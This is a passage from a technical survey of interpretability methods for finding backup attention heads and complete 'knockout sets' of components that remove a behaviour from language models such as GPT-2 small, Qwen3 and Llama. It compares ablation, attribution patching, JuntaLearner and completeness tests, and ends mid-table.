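A small example from Gong and colleagues' proof shows why the second measurement is necessary. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary component is working and 0 when it is ablated. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup and $n$ the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1 unless ablated. The output is

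$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

In the intact model $q = 1$, so the output is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient of the output with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula, so its ablation effect and gradient are also zero. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must give the backup and the irrelevant component the same value. Once the primary component is ablated, $y = b$, and ablating the backup changes the output from 1 to 0.

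Growth also picks up backups that respond only to the loss of several components. Suppose $u$ takes over only when primaries $s$ and $t$ have both failed. Ablating $u$ with $s$, or $u$ with $t$, changes nothing, and only ablating all three reveals what $u$ does. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of its interactions with every non-empty group $R$ of primary components:

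$$(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - (z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

For a pair, $I_{\{u,s\}}$ is the effect of ablating both components minus the effects of ablating each separately. For a larger group, it is the effect of ablating the whole group minus the effects already attributed to its smaller subgroups. Conditional co-ablation measures the sum of these terms without calculating each one. Each candidate has seven terms when there are three primaries and 1,023 when there are ten.

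Larger models have too many components to ablate one by one, so methods for them usually estimate the effect of each ablation instead. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt if each position counts separately. They study attribution patching (AtP), which estimates the effect of ablating a component by multiplying the change the ablation would make to the component's output by the gradient of the task score with respect to that output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once.

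Self-repair can make this estimate much too small. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and later components offset 0.9 of it, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the offset by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The improved version, AtP*, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the layer that compensates prevents its offset from cancelling the direct effect. Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects AtP had badly underestimated and this step corrected. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, consistent with this explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

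This correction helps find primary components whose loss the model would repair. It does not expose a perfectly dormant backup, because the model still runs with its primary components in place. In the example above, $1 - q$ stays at zero no matter which layer's gradient is blocked.

AtP* includes a statistical check that patches random groups of the remaining components to bound how large an effect AtP* could have missed. The check also misses dormant backups, because it assumes that effects roughly add up and bounds each component's individual effect, which is zero for a dormant backup.

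### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every backup ranks above every other head.

| Score | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Difference between the two |
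|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (conditional co-ablation) |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the model with and without the name movers matters more than the choice of score. Every score is better at identifying the backups when the name movers are removed, and better still when its value in the intact model is subtracted. AtP* does almost as well as real ablation when used this way, and it takes 24 forward and 24 backward passes instead of 283 forward passes, but the gradient requires the researcher to specify the right and wrong names. For a search over neurons, it would make sense to shortlist candidates by the gradient difference and then test them by ablation.

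Ranking heads by the difference between the two measurements gave an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and the top 20 contained only six of the eight known backups. Ranking by the ratio instead gave an AUC of 0.984 and placed all eight in the top 20, although division risks instability.

Some of the unlabelled heads near the top may also be backups, because Wang and colleagues' threshold was arbitrary. They based their labels on direct effects measured after the knockout, so the labels may favour similar methods. One such method, which scores each head by the change in its direct contribution, recovers the labels even better, with an AUC of 0.971.

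To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without ablating the name movers, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The list contained three of the known backups plus heads 11.1 and 11.6. As a group, these five responded more to the knockout than matched control heads did. Conditional co-ablation recovered them with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model. Heads 11.1 and 11.6 are therefore also worth testing when assembling a knockout set for this task.

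The score also separates the known backups from other late heads, with an AUC of 0.909 among late heads alone. This check matters because all eight known backups are in the last three layers, so a score that merely favoured late heads would also have a high AUC across all heads. The final score does not depend on the rescaling that follows an ablation, since fixing the normalisation scales at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.983. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

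### Dependence on the primary set

Conditional co-ablation needs the primary set as input and gives a wrong ranking if that set is wrong. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With each of these as the primary set, the average AUC for the known backups was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore grow in response to losing the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

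It is better to start with a few components that clearly produce the behaviour than to include doubtful ones, because an incomplete primary set does less harm than one containing wrong components. Starting from one name mover instead of three still gave an AUC of 0.94, and starting from two gave 0.97. Adding heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

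### Whether the selected heads do the backups' work

Finding labelled heads is useful only if those heads sustain the behaviour. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and fixed the outputs of the eight highest-ranked heads at their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads' response to the ablation evidently helps sustain the behaviour.

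But this freezing test does not identify backups. The eight heads that AtP* ranks highest in the intact model include no known backup, yet freezing them lowered the logit difference by 1.36. This may be because a frozen negative name mover keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength. Ablating the same head would remove that suppression and raise the logit difference, so a head that causes a large loss when frozen is not necessarily a good candidate for a knockout set.

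Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads complete a circuit. They ablated only the three name movers, not every subset that the completeness criterion covers, and compared how much the scores of the circuit and the full model fell. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the known backups, 0.24 with the eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and 0.50 with random heads.

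But ranking heads only by their effect after the knockout produced a set that closed the gap further, to 0.18, although only one head in it was a known backup. Matching the model's response to one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads. A full test would also ablate other subsets.

The most relevant test for someone removing a behaviour is to ablate the selected heads together with the name movers:

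| Also ablated | Accuracy on the name task | Distance from the known-backup knockout, in logits | Divergence on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 known backups | 71% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Top 8 from conditional co-ablation | 78% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Next 8 from conditional co-ablation | 55% | 2.03 | 0.86 |
| Top 8 from AtP* in the intact model | 18% | 2.70 | 0.47 |
| 8 random heads | – | 1.24 | 0.24 |

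The distance column gives the average per-prompt gap between the logit difference after each knockout and the logit difference after knocking out the known backups. Gong and colleagues treat a small distance as a sign that a method has found the right heads. The random heads have a distance of 1.24, close to the 0.99 for conditional co-ablation. Knocking out only the name movers would also give a distance of at least 1.02, because the average logit difference is 2.29 with the name movers knocked out and 1.27 with the known backups knocked out too. A distance of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

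The full output distribution gives better support. After the conditional co-ablation knockout, it diverged by 0.17 from the distribution after the known-backup knockout, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

Matching the known-backup knockout is also the wrong goal if the aim is to remove the behaviour, because that knockout leaves much of it in place. Knocking out the selected heads leaves GPT-2 small right on 78% of prompts, slightly more than knocking out the known backups does. Knocking out the next eight heads damages the task more but causes about six times as much disruption elsewhere. Knocking out the AtP* heads seems to do more than remove the behaviour, since the resulting 18% accuracy is far below chance if accuracy here means preferring the right name to the wrong one.

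The top eight heads are therefore only the start of a complete knockout set. A researcher can add the ones that pass an ablation test to the primary set and scan again. Each further scan takes about half as much computation as the first, because it reuses the measurements from the intact model. Testing the heads first matters because every unrelated head in the primary set makes the next ranking worse.

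### Other mechanisms and models

Evidence from other parts of the circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), each with three prompt formats. After ablating a set, they froze each remaining head to measure its contribution to repair, then compared the ranking by contribution with the ranking by growth. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive in 11 of the 12 cases and averaged 0.123. It was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate token heads. Growth therefore helps somewhat in identifying the heads that repair the loss, but they still need to be tested.

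They also tried the method on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. The behaviour was continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In every model, ablating these along with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest did more damage than ablating them along with ten random heads. The ratio of damage ranged from 1.9 to 22.5 and averaged 6.7 across model families.

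AtP*, applied to the intact model alone, averaged slightly more, at 6.9, although conditional co-ablation did better on five of the eight models. The result shows that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter in other models, but not that it does so better than AtP*, which takes less compute. It also does not show that those heads are backups, since these models have no labelled ones. The test measures damage to the behaviour, and removing a head that was important all along can cause the same damage as removing a backup.

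### Heads that are active together

Backups might also be detectable because they are active on the same prompts as the primary components. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts. This required no ablation and gave an AUC of 0.93. The result is consistent with their proof, which covers scores computed from one component at a time, because this score compares heads with each other. The ranking put three known backups in its top eight, while conditional co-ablation put four there.

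Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" did better still, with an AUC of 0.96, but choosing that score requires already knowing what the backups do. Attention patterns can also mislead. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, found that early in Pythia 1B's training, some heads attended strongly to the previous token although ablating them did no harm.

In the main experiment, Xu looks for whole circuits among heads that are active together, without starting from a primary set. For each prompt, a head counts as "on" if its largest attention weight is above that head's median. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each pair of heads is linked after accounting for the others, and a clustering algorithm groups the most strongly linked heads. Xu then zeroes a group and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

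On ordinary text, two models with about a billion parameters gave clear results. Ablating ten heads in OLMo 1B cut its next-token accuracy from 28% to 10%, and ablating nine heads in Pythia 1B cut it from 28% to 21%. Xu also reports that both models passed on artificial repeated sequences, but OLMo 1B got only 1% of those predictions right before any ablation, so its pass is poor evidence of a circuit for that task.

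The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward blocks. Clustering found almost nothing on ordinary text until Xu sorted the prompts by which blocks they used. One group of prompts then showed a much stronger pattern than random sorting produced. But ablating the 22 heads identified from this pattern improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other prompts than on those where the pattern appeared.

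Heads can be active together because they share an input, without doing the same job or anything useful. Even a group that passes the ablation test may mix primary components, backups and the heads that feed them. Co-activation is therefore most useful for finding extra candidates, since it takes little compute. A researcher can then ablate those candidates with the primary components already removed.

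## Searching for knockout sets when no primary set is known

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, the obvious alternative is to ablate each component separately, rank the components by the damage this causes, and use the highest-ranked ones as the knockout set. This set can miss components that matter only in combination, and can include several components whose ablation causes the same damage.

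### Preemption

Philosophers have a standard example of the problem, which appears in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. In cases like this, which philosophers call preemption, Suzy's throw broke the bottle but fails the usual test for a cause, which is that the effect would not have happened without it.

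In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), the remedy is to apply the test while holding some other fact fixed as it actually was. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies the example to neural networks, where a primary component corresponds to Suzy and its backup to Billy. A perfect backup would hide the primary completely. But in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that real backups seem to compensate for only part of the lost effect, so the primary usually still appears in a ranking, though lower than it should.

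The case is harder under overdetermination, when two causes act at the same moment and either would be enough alone. Two neurons might each be able to push a third close to its maximum, so that ablating either one changes little. A researcher then has no visible primary component to ablate first and may have to search over sets of components. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, where contributions more often add up and so can be detected one at a time.

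Testing every combination is impractical. Mueller instead recommends ablating a component where it is active and also activating it where it is normally inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears.

### What single-component scores leave out

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of ablating two MLPs in GPT-2 small, separately and together. The model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the score is its average logit for endings above 32 minus its average logit for the rest. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. If the two were independent, ablating both would lower it by 0.891, but the actual fall is 1.107. The difference of 0.216 is an interaction that the separate ablations don't measure.

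For a larger set $C$, let $L(C)$ be the fall in the score when a researcher ablates all of it. Then

$$L(C) = \sum_{c \in C} L(\{c\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

where $I(T)$ is the interaction among the components in $T$. A one-at-a-time ranking measures only the first sum. For two components the second sum has one term, but for eleven it has 2,036.

The interaction between two components is positive when they can stand in for each other, as the two MLPs partly can, and negative when one depends on the other. On the name task, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and ablating induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.08, but ablating both lowers it by only 1.79, so their interaction is −0.50. Head 8.6 uses information that head 5.5 supplies, so a ranking that puts both near the top counts some of the same damage twice.

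### Removing and restoring

The two tests that Mueller recommends can rank components very differently. A removal test, often called noising, runs the model on the normal prompt but replaces one component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. A restoration test, or denoising, runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives one component its output from the normal prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the two results differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

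They ran both tests on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, none carried over from the normal prompt. The table gives each head's effect on the logit difference, with its rank in brackets:

| Head | Role | Removal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) |
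| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.38 (10) | 0.82 (3) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.11 (20) | 0.48 (4) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) |

Removing name mover 9.6 alone raises the logit difference, so a researcher working down the removal ranking would reach it almost last. The nine highest-ranked heads detect the repeated name or steer the name movers away from it. Ablating those heads may still remove the behaviour, because the name movers and their backups both depend on this steering. But the set would include induction heads, which the model also uses for other tasks.

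Restoration has the opposite bias. It gives almost no credit to the steering heads, because the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. But it ranks the three name movers in the top three places and six of the eight backups in the next nine. So on this task, restoring heads one at a time would have supplied the primary set that conditional co-ablation needs, along with most of the backups.

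Restoration works for those backups because many of them are already active in the intact model. Three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Removing head 11.2 from the intact model, by contrast, raises the logit difference by 0.36, but removing it after the name movers lowers it by 0.24. Both single-head tests rank 11.2 near the bottom, and only a joint ablation shows that it belongs in the knockout set.

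The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. With three-name prompts, the rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.51. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the correlation rose to 0.92, but none of the four induction heads then ranked in the removal test's top 26.

Interactions can make a larger knockout do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated. The 26 heads have a removal score of 4.75 / 3.68, or 1.29. With a tolerance of 0.1, they are not a complete knockout set on these prompts, because ablating them takes the logit difference well below the floor, which is its value with all 144 heads ablated.

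### Sorting the links with both tests

Chen and colleagues use the disagreement between the two tests to work out how components combine. Suppose two components feed a third:

| Link | Remove one input from the intact run | Restore one input to the corrupted run | Which test finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The third component stops working | No change, because the other input is still missing | Removal |
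| OR | No change, because the other input is enough | The third component works again | Restoration |
| Sum | Its output falls | Its output rises | Both |

Heimersheim and Nanda had already described the AND and OR cases. Chen and colleagues added sums as a third case and used the pattern to classify connections. They search for a circuit with each test separately, then label a connection an AND if only the removal search finds it, an OR if only the restoration search finds it, and part of a sum if both do.

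The two searches must return about the same number of connections. If the removal search returns many more, some of the extra ones will belong to sums that the restoration search was too strict to include, and the rule will mislabel them as ANDs. The best ratio in their tests was 1.03 to 1.12 removal connections per restoration connection, so they used equal numbers.

They added the second test to three existing search methods, all of which normally use removal alone:

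- ACDC goes through the connections one by one and permanently discards any whose removal changes little. They changed it to add up the effects from both tests before deciding.
- EAP, a version of attribution patching for connections, estimates every effect from gradients. They added the estimates from the normal and corrupted runs.
- Edge Pruning learns a mask over all the connections at once. Training one mask on both objectives could make their gradients interfere, so they trained two and averaged them.

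A removal search such as ACDC finds only one input of an OR. If A and B can each produce the behaviour alone, removing A changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing B then destroys the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. EAP finds neither input, because it estimates each input's effect with the other still in place.

Measurements on the name task fit the labels. When one connection in a typical AND pair was ablated, the divergence attributed to the pair fell from 0.50 to at most 0.04. For OR pairs, it fell from 0.28 to 0.27, and for sum pairs, it fell from 0.65 to about half that. These results mainly check consistency, since the sorting rule selects connections that respond this way.

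A better test is how much of the behaviour survives when a researcher removes the circuit. The table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy on the name task after removing 1,000 connections, where lower is better:

| Search method | Removal test only | Restoration test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement comes from the restoration test, and combining the tests adds at most 0.03. This fits the earlier rule for knockouts, since restoration finds the ORs and sums, whose inputs must all be cut. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour without knowing how its parts combine could use the restoration test alone with little loss. The accuracies rank the methods, but without a floor for comparison they do not show whether any of these circuits is a complete knockout set.

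The combined search was also more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, using both tests reduced the average difference by about 90 connections for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

In a small unlearning experiment, removing the circuit each method found for harmful answers to a set of questions made the model less accurate at reproducing those answers. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 29% with EAP's circuit removed, to 31% with Edge Pruning's and to 13% with the combined method's.

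The sorting rule has no label for other kinds of link, such as an XOR, where the receiving component works only if exactly one of its two inputs does. It also classifies connections one receiving component at a time, so two components that compensate for each other through a long chain of later components might not appear as an OR anywhere.

### Searching over whole sets

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, score sets of components instead of single ones, and they adapt the remedy for preemption. While ablating a set $S$, they can hold some later components $W$ at the values they had in the intact run, so that these cannot compensate. They call the held components witnesses. The score of the set is

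$$\text{loss}(S; W) = Y(\text{intact}) - Y(S \text{ ablated},\ W \text{ held})$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference. Since nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, they choose the witnesses at random and average over many choices.

Scoring every set is out of the question, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth trying:

1. Give every candidate head an inclusion score of zero.
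2. Add random noise to the inclusion scores and take the $k$ highest heads as a set. Draw several sets this way.
3. For each set, choose witnesses at random from the later heads. A setting fixes whether to hold none, half or all of them.
4. Ablate each set by patching in its outputs from an altered prompt, and measure the loss.
5. Adjust the inclusion scores so that sets with large losses become more likely.
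6. Repeat from step 2, reducing $k$ when the leading heads stop changing or the stage runs out of steps.

In GPT-2 small, the set size $k$ goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets come first because they are more likely to contain a primary component together with its backups, which reveals their joint effect. Small sets then separate the heads that caused the loss from those that were only drawn with them by chance.

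Step 5 needs a gradient, but the choice to include a head in a set or leave it out has no useful gradient. The method therefore ablates whole heads when it runs the model but calculates the gradient as if each head could be partly included.

JuntaLearner ranks heads by the sum of their gradients over the whole run, not by their final inclusion scores. The optimiser evens out the size of its updates, so a head with a large effect and a head with a small but consistent effect can finish with the same inclusion score. Before summing, JuntaLearner rescales each step to a similar size and then caps any single contribution at three times that head's typical value, so that one lucky draw cannot determine the ranking. The top $n$ heads form the knockout set of size $n$.

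On the name task, holding later components fixed changes which components look like the main cause. With nothing held fixed, the backup name movers score 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over sets and witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

The second order is the right one for explaining the intact model. It matters less for a knockout, which must include both groups and lets the remaining heads respond. Ablating a name mover and its backup together also reveals their joint effect without any witnesses, so drawing large sets already provides part of the benefit of using witnesses.

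### Results on fifteen tasks

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks for each model: the name task, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated list of words, and tracking which object is in which box.

They evaluate each set with no witnesses held. Their measure of removal, which they call "kill", is the same as the removal score $R$. A second measure, "net", subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks:

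$$\text{net}(S) = \min\big(1, R(S)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\big(0, R_j(S)\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is the removal score of the same set on another task $j$. Suppose a knockout removes 90% of the target behaviour and has removal scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.3 on four other tasks. The improvement on the last task counts as zero, so the average damage is 0.15 and the net score is 0.75. A net score near zero means the knockout harms the other tasks about as much as the target.

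To summarise a whole ranking, they average each measure over sets of 1 to about 25 heads, giving small sets extra weight. The largest sets may therefore remove much more than a mean removal score of 0.65 suggests. The researchers also cap each score at 1, so a set that pushes the model far below the floor gets the maximum score, although it would not meet the definition of a complete knockout set.

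| Ranking method | Removal | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net on any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Head-by-head removal, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Head-by-head removal, by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

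The default version of JuntaLearner barely beats ordinary head-by-head patching, with 0.65 against 0.64 on removal and 0.48 against 0.47 on net. The tuned version does better, but some of its lead must come from selection, because its settings for each task are the best of 24 to 76 configurations, judged by the same scores that the table reports.

Head-by-head patching may work so well because it finds shared inputs, such as the heads that influence both the name movers and their backups. If so, interactions would hinder explaining a behaviour more than removing it, at least for these tasks.

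Keeping the sign of each effect matters more than the choice between these two methods. A signed ranking puts heads at the top if removing them lowers the score and at the bottom if removing them raises it. Ranking by magnitude mixes the two groups, and the mean removal score falls from 0.64 to 0.56. With three-name prompts, a magnitude ranking for the name task would start with negative name mover 10.7, whose ablation makes the right answer more likely.

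The net score also reveals sets that remove a behaviour by damaging something the model uses more generally. On Qwen3, a signed version of EAP that averages gradients over several intermediate inputs matched the best methods on removal for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. This method tended to choose the same heads regardless of the task.

Blocking compensation, the most distinctive part of the method, helped mainly on Qwen3. By default, the method holds no witnesses on any of the three models, so the near-tie in the table involves no blocking. To compare settings, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs. It predicted that holding every later head would lower all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it predicted a better net score but worse removal and faithfulness. On each of Qwen3's five tasks, the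 runs with the highest net score held witnesses. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they did not investigate this.

They consider the benefit of starting with large sets the clearest sign that combinations matter. Their statistical model predicted that starting with large sets would give better scores on all three models than training on single heads throughout, but every predicted difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence is not strong.

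Speed is a clearer advantage on large models. Head-by-head patching needs a run for every head on every prompt, while JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets per step and prompts per step. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for head-by-head patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than head-by-head patching. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, it therefore makes sense to start with signed head-by-head patching.

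### Training to keep a behaviour or to remove it

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also learns a ranking by trying sets of different sizes. But it ablates everything outside the chosen set and adjusts the ranking to preserve the behaviour, whereas JuntaLearner normally ablates the set itself and adjusts the ranking to destroy the behaviour.

The two objectives rank backups differently. If the name movers are already in a set, adding a backup does little to preserve the behaviour, so training for faithfulness gives the backup a low rank. If the name movers have already been ablated, ablating the backup damages the behaviour much more, so training for removal is more likely to rank it higher. The reverse holds for the inputs to an AND, because a faithful set needs all of them and a knockout set needs only one.

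Of the fifteen combinations of model and task, Matryoshka attribution had the better faithfulness score on eight, but JuntaLearner's default version had the better removal score on twelve and the better net score on thirteen. On twelve further combinations from the MIB benchmark, Matryoshka attribution reached high faithfulness with smaller sets, while an untuned run of JuntaLearner again had better removal and net scores.

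## Testing the set for completeness and for collateral damage

A knockout set that reduces the target behaviour to the floor may work only on the prompts a researcher used to find it, or it may damage the model so badly that every other behaviour fails too. The tests for completeness come first because side effects matter little if the set leaves the behaviour in place.

### Score the set on new prompts

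The easiest test is to recalculate the removal score on prompts not used in the search. Any set's score depends partly on luck with the particular prompts, so a researcher who picks the highest-scoring of many sets is partly selecting for luck. Li and Subramani built circuits from 1,000 prompts per task and measured every ablation on 200 others. The intact score and the floor should also come from the new prompts.

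Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, apply this check to every set of heads they name. They study how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn invented labels from a prompt. A prompt might label unhappy sentences "bar" and happy ones "foo" a dozen times, then end with a new sentence for the model to label. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats, which equals the difference between their logits.

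Gao and Gao used one draw of prompts to choose 20 "readers" in Qwen3-4B, heads that attend to the labels of earlier sentences in the same class as the new one. On a fresh draw, ablating these heads lowered the score by 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.95), while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. They report an intact score of 0.68 for prompts with twelve examples. If the fresh prompts had a similar intact score and the floor is zero, the removal score was about 1.1, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.4. The readers clearly matter, but the experiment is too imprecise to show whether the set meets a tolerance of 0.1.

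The number of prompts needed depends on how much the score varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that after the ablation, GPT-2 small's logit differences on the name task still have the standard deviation of 1.45 estimated earlier for the intact model. The average over 100 prompts then has a margin of error of about 0.28, which is most of the 0.36 that a tolerance of 0.1 allows. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error falls to 0.09.

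### Search for subsets that expose a gap

A circuit can bring the behaviour to its floor when all of it is gone and still leave out heads that matter. The completeness criterion for circuits looks for such heads by ablating the same subset of the circuit in both the circuit and the full model and comparing the scores. Wang and colleagues searched for subsets with a large gap in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets of the 26 heads at random.
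- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They built subsets greedily. Starting with no heads, they repeatedly drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one that scored highest. They ran this search ten times and kept the five subsets with the largest gaps.

Only the greedy search found large gaps, the largest being 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Its subsets mixed heads from several classes. For example, one contained name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. Wang and colleagues could not say what they could learn from such a mixture about the missing parts of the circuit.

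The search may not have found the largest gaps. The main text describes each step as maximising the gap, but the pseudocode in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, a search that maximised the gap directly might find larger ones.

Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on a cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. It failed even the easy tests, because the full model kept much more of the behaviour than the circuit did after losing the same heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits differed from the full model by similarly large amounts, so doubling the number of heads had fixed the failures that were easy to find but not the worst ones.

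Passing such tests cannot prove completeness, because 26 heads have 67,108,864 subsets. If ten random subsets all pass, about a quarter of all subsets could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level. Random subsets are also usually too large. They contain 13 heads on average, and only 1.4% contain seven or fewer, whereas the four greedy subsets that Wang and colleagues list contain between four and seven. Testing every subset at ten a second would take 78 days and would cover only one set of prompts and one replacement value.

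It makes sense to concentrate on small, mixed subsets and to follow up any large gap between the full model and the circuit. If the full model does much better after both lose the same heads, some head outside the circuit is contributing to the behaviour and is a candidate for the knockout set.

### Decide when to stop adding backups

After ablating the whole set, the researcher scans the remaining components again, for example by conditional co-ablation, adds any that have gained importance, and repeats. Wang and colleagues stopped after one round, having found eight heads above their 2% threshold. When Gong and colleagues zeroed those eight and the three name movers, about half of the logit difference remained, so one round was not enough.

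It is better to base the threshold on the model itself, stopping the search when no remaining component gains more than randomly chosen components do on fresh prompts. But this rule can still end the search too early if many components each contribute a little to the behaviour. On the name task, 2% of the logit difference is about 0.07, so 30 heads just below that threshold could together contribute about 2.1. Gao and Gao's readers are an example. Ablating any single reader lowered the score by at most 0.09, but ablating 20 together lowered it by 0.74.

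The scan will also miss two remaining components if either one can produce the behaviour on its own. In both cases the score stays above the floor, but no single component stands out. The researcher then has to ablate the remaining candidates in groups, such as a layer at a time, and search within any group that lowers the score.

A knockout set can bring the logit difference down to the floor and still be incomplete, because remaining components that support the right name may be cancelling others that oppose it. A final scan should therefore cover both increases and decreases in the logit difference. If ablating one more head raises it well above the floor, something in the model still supports the right name.

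The search can reasonably stop when the removal score is within the tolerance on new prompts and ablating any further component or tested group does not move it out of that range. Some searches will never meet both conditions without seriously damaging other behaviours, because each round is likely to add heads that those behaviours need. In that case, the researcher should stop and report the set as incomplete, with its removal score.

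### Change the format of the prompts

New prompts from the same templates cannot reveal a mechanism that the model uses only on another format. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the 26-head circuit on prompts that repeat both names, made by inserting "Mary was happy" before the part in which John gives away a drink. The three-step method of discarding repeated names fails on these prompts because it discards both. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", although less strongly. The paper also used prompts that mention "Mary" three times.

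| Mentions of "Mary" | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
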